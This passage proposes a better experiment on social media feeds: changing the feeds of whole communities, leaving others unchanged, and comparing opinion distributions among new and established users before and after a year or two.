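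A better test would change the feeds of whole communities, such as all the users of some regional networks or discussion groups, and leave the feeds of other communities unchanged. It would follow both new and established users, and compare the full distribution of opinions in each community before and after. If opinions were still distributed the same way after a year or two in communities with more new content and fewer reposts, it would be much harder to argue that earlier trials were too small and too short.
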